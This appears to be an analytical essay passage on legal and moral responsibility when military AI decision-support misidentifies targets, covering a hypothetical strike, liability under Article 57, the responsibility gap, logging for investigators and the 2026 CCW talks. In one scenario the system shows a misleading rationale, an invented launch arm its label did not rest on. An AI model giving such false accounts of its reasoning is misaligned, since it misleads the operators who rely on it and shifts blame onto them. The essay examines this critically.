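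### One lorry and three screens

In an invented version of the warehouse case, the truck is carrying irrigation pipes. The vision model labels it a missile launcher, with a score of 0.87, mainly because of the tyre tracks around it. The analyst recommends a strike, the commander approves it, and artillery kills the driver and three warehouse workers. The truck had stood there for six hours, and a drone could have made a second, lower pass in 15 minutes. The developer's trials had shown that the label was wrong four times in ten when it was based on tracks.

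The analyst's screen might have shown her any of the following:

- No explanation: she sees only the label and the score.
- A misleading explanation: a written rationale mentions "a raised launch arm behind the cab". The lorry has no such arm, and the model's label did not depend on one.
- A faithful explanation, which she ignores: "This label rests mainly on tyre tracks. In trials, four in ten such labels were wrong."

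| Who | No explanation | Misleading explanation | Faithful explanation, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Did not ask for a second pass | Less to blame if the footage was too blurred to show an arm, more if it clearly showed none | Recommended a strike despite a serious doubt she knew about |
| Commander | Approved on one source without knowing the error rate | The same, and worse if he knew nobody had tested the rationales | Reckless if he saw the warning, careless if he never asked |
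| Developer | Withheld the trial results | Withheld the results and presented invented reasons as the model's own | Little to answer for beyond a poor model |
| State | Failed to verify when it could, and fielded a model without proper tests | The same, and its own software misled its own staff | Its forces had the warning and attacked anyway |

All three strikes break Article 57, because a second pass was feasible. The explanation would matter more to the state's liability if the lorry had been about to drive away. Tribunals consider what the attacker could reasonably have believed on the information available. If the analyst had no explanation and the model had a good general record, she might reasonably have believed the label. If she had the faithful warning, she could not reasonably have believed it, and the presumption of civilian status should have stopped the attack. An explanation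 citing the false launch arm would make her mistake look even more reasonable than having no explanation. A misleading explanation could therefore excuse the people who relied on it, and the families would have to look for fault among those who bought and approved the software.

A war-crimes conviction would be unlikely for the first two strikes. A prosecutor could argue recklessness for the third, but even that case would be difficult at the International Criminal Court, because an analyst who had read the warning could still have thought the lorry was probably a launcher.

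The warning also protects the developer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. The developer could give that warning in other ways, but a sentence on the analyst's screen would help the developer's defence and make the analyst's harder.

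### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The makers and users of a machine that learns may be unable to do either, in which case nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft might choose wrongly. The commander could not control its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

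Both arguments concern machines that act by themselves. In decision support, a person makes the decision and can always be identified. There can still be a gap in responsibility if that person had no way of knowing that the advice was wrong.

One reply is that a commander who relies on a system he doesn't understand is at fault for the earlier decision to rely on it, which he did control, just as a driver is at fault for taking an unfamiliar vehicle onto a motorway without trying the brakes. This argument is convincing in the case of the pipe lorry when the screen gave no explanation, because the commander knew that he didn't know the error rate. It is less convincing if headquarters issued the software and ordered his unit to use it, because most of the fault then belongs to headquarters.

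The reply also doesn't cover mistakes by people who understood a system well enough. Suppose sound tests show that one in 100 of a model's labels is wrong, and officers then carefully approve 500 strikes based on its labels. About five will hit the wrong target, and it's possible that none of the officers will be at fault. Human scouts make mistakes too, so this problem isn't unique to AI. But someone decided that one error in 100 was good enough, and in effect accepted about five mistaken strikes. The rules on precautions mostly apply to individual attacks, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for that decision.

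The moral gap is therefore narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest, since someone further up the chain is often at fault. The gap in criminal law is wider, because careless reliance on a system's advice can be a serious fault without being a war crime. After American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. Its investigators had found that the people involved did not know they were firing on a hospital.

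### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the operator of an automated system will be wrongly blamed when the system fails. She compares the operator to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator, by taking the blame, protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light indicated that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close. Early accounts emphasised operator error, although the panel had misled the operators much as the invented launch arm misled the analyst.

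The study of the nurse and the fatal AI error suggested that the public may blame operators equally, regardless of how much control they had.

An explanation can close part of the responsibility gap, because someone who knew an output was doubtful can fairly be held responsible for ignoring the doubt. It can also shift blame to the person who clicked "approve". Suppose the analyst who ignored the tyre-track warning had 20 seconds for each target, and similar warnings appeared beside 300 other targets that day. The file would show that she had been warned, but not that she had a realistic chance to act on the warning, and it might not mention the officers who set the pace.

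An explanation should add to an operator's responsibility only if she had time to read it, enough training to understand it and the authority to refuse the strike. If she lacked any of these, the explanation is better evidence against the people who designed her job than against her.

### Records for investigators

An explanation shown before a strike has to be short enough to read and early enough to change the decision. A log for investigators can be very long, since nobody need read it unless something goes wrong. For the lorry, it should hold:

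- the footage and other data that the model received, with their provenance;
- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- what each person's screen displayed, for how long, and which files they opened;
- who recommended, approved or objected to the strike, and when;
- the orders in force about pace, and any checks that staff had permission to skip;
- the test results and warnings that the developer gave the armed forces.

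If investigators had the original data and model, they could blank out the tyre tracks, run the case again and see the label change, which would show that the rationale about the launch arm was false. If the army had replaced the model and deleted the old version, the investigators would be testing a different system. An explanation that a newer model generates after the strike isn't evidence of what the analyst saw or of what produced the label.

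The orders and test results matter because they let investigators look beyond the analyst. A log that recorded only her clicks would make it even easier to blame her for failures she had little control over.

The Lieber Institute article supports having both kinds of information. In it, Sari argues that people may assign a verification task to a system only if the operator can anticipate how it will perform the task and account afterwards for how it did. He is writing about autonomous weapons, but the test also suits advice. Training and trials mostly help operators anticipate the system's performance, and logs mostly help them account for it.

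The state whose conduct is in question usually holds the logs, as with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation of the Minab school strike. Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to report breaches to the competent authorities, but it gives the victims' families no right to see the file.

### The talks in Geneva

The most advanced international talks concern lethal autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the expert group agreed by consensus on elements for a future instrument. Their definition covers systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A program that recommends a lorry as a target to a commander does not fit that definition, though it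 might count as a component if it could also provide input to an autonomous weapon.

The drafts have not consistently required explainability. In January, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the latest version no longer required effects to be "explainable to those responsible for their use". The June draft again required the critical functions of these weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) cites a similar paragraph in the July draft and lists it among the provisions states must keep.

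*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats led a rewrite of the text in the last 15 hours. The rewrite reportedly removed the words "predictable and reliable" and a requirement for human review before attacking targets selected by AI. That requirement would have been the provision most closely related to decision support.

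Austria's delegate confirmed part of this account at a meeting the following week, complaining of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes by "a few delegations", without naming them. According to the automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the remaining text required that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This requirement is closer to predictability than to an explanation of a particular output.

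He also mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability. A draft discussed in March had stated that neither can be transferred to a machine, which Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed. Under this principle, the software cannot be held responsible, but the principle does not help decide whether the analyst, the commander or the developer should be. ThePrint reported that In den Bosch said in March that some participants wanted new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in the law. Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully applies and that each state should decide its own form of human control.

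In November, the convention's Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that the United States preferred voluntary norms. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block one.

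Advice to a human decision-maker remains largely outside these talks. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, recommended that states consider whether decision support needs its own multilateral process. It also said any new policy should draw on the work on autonomous weapons, particularly on human oversight, legal compliance and accountability. A December 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on military AI is broad enough to include decision support and affirms that international law applies, but it is not binding. The Assembly votes by majority, so it could start a separate process without American or Russian consent, though both countries could ignore the result.
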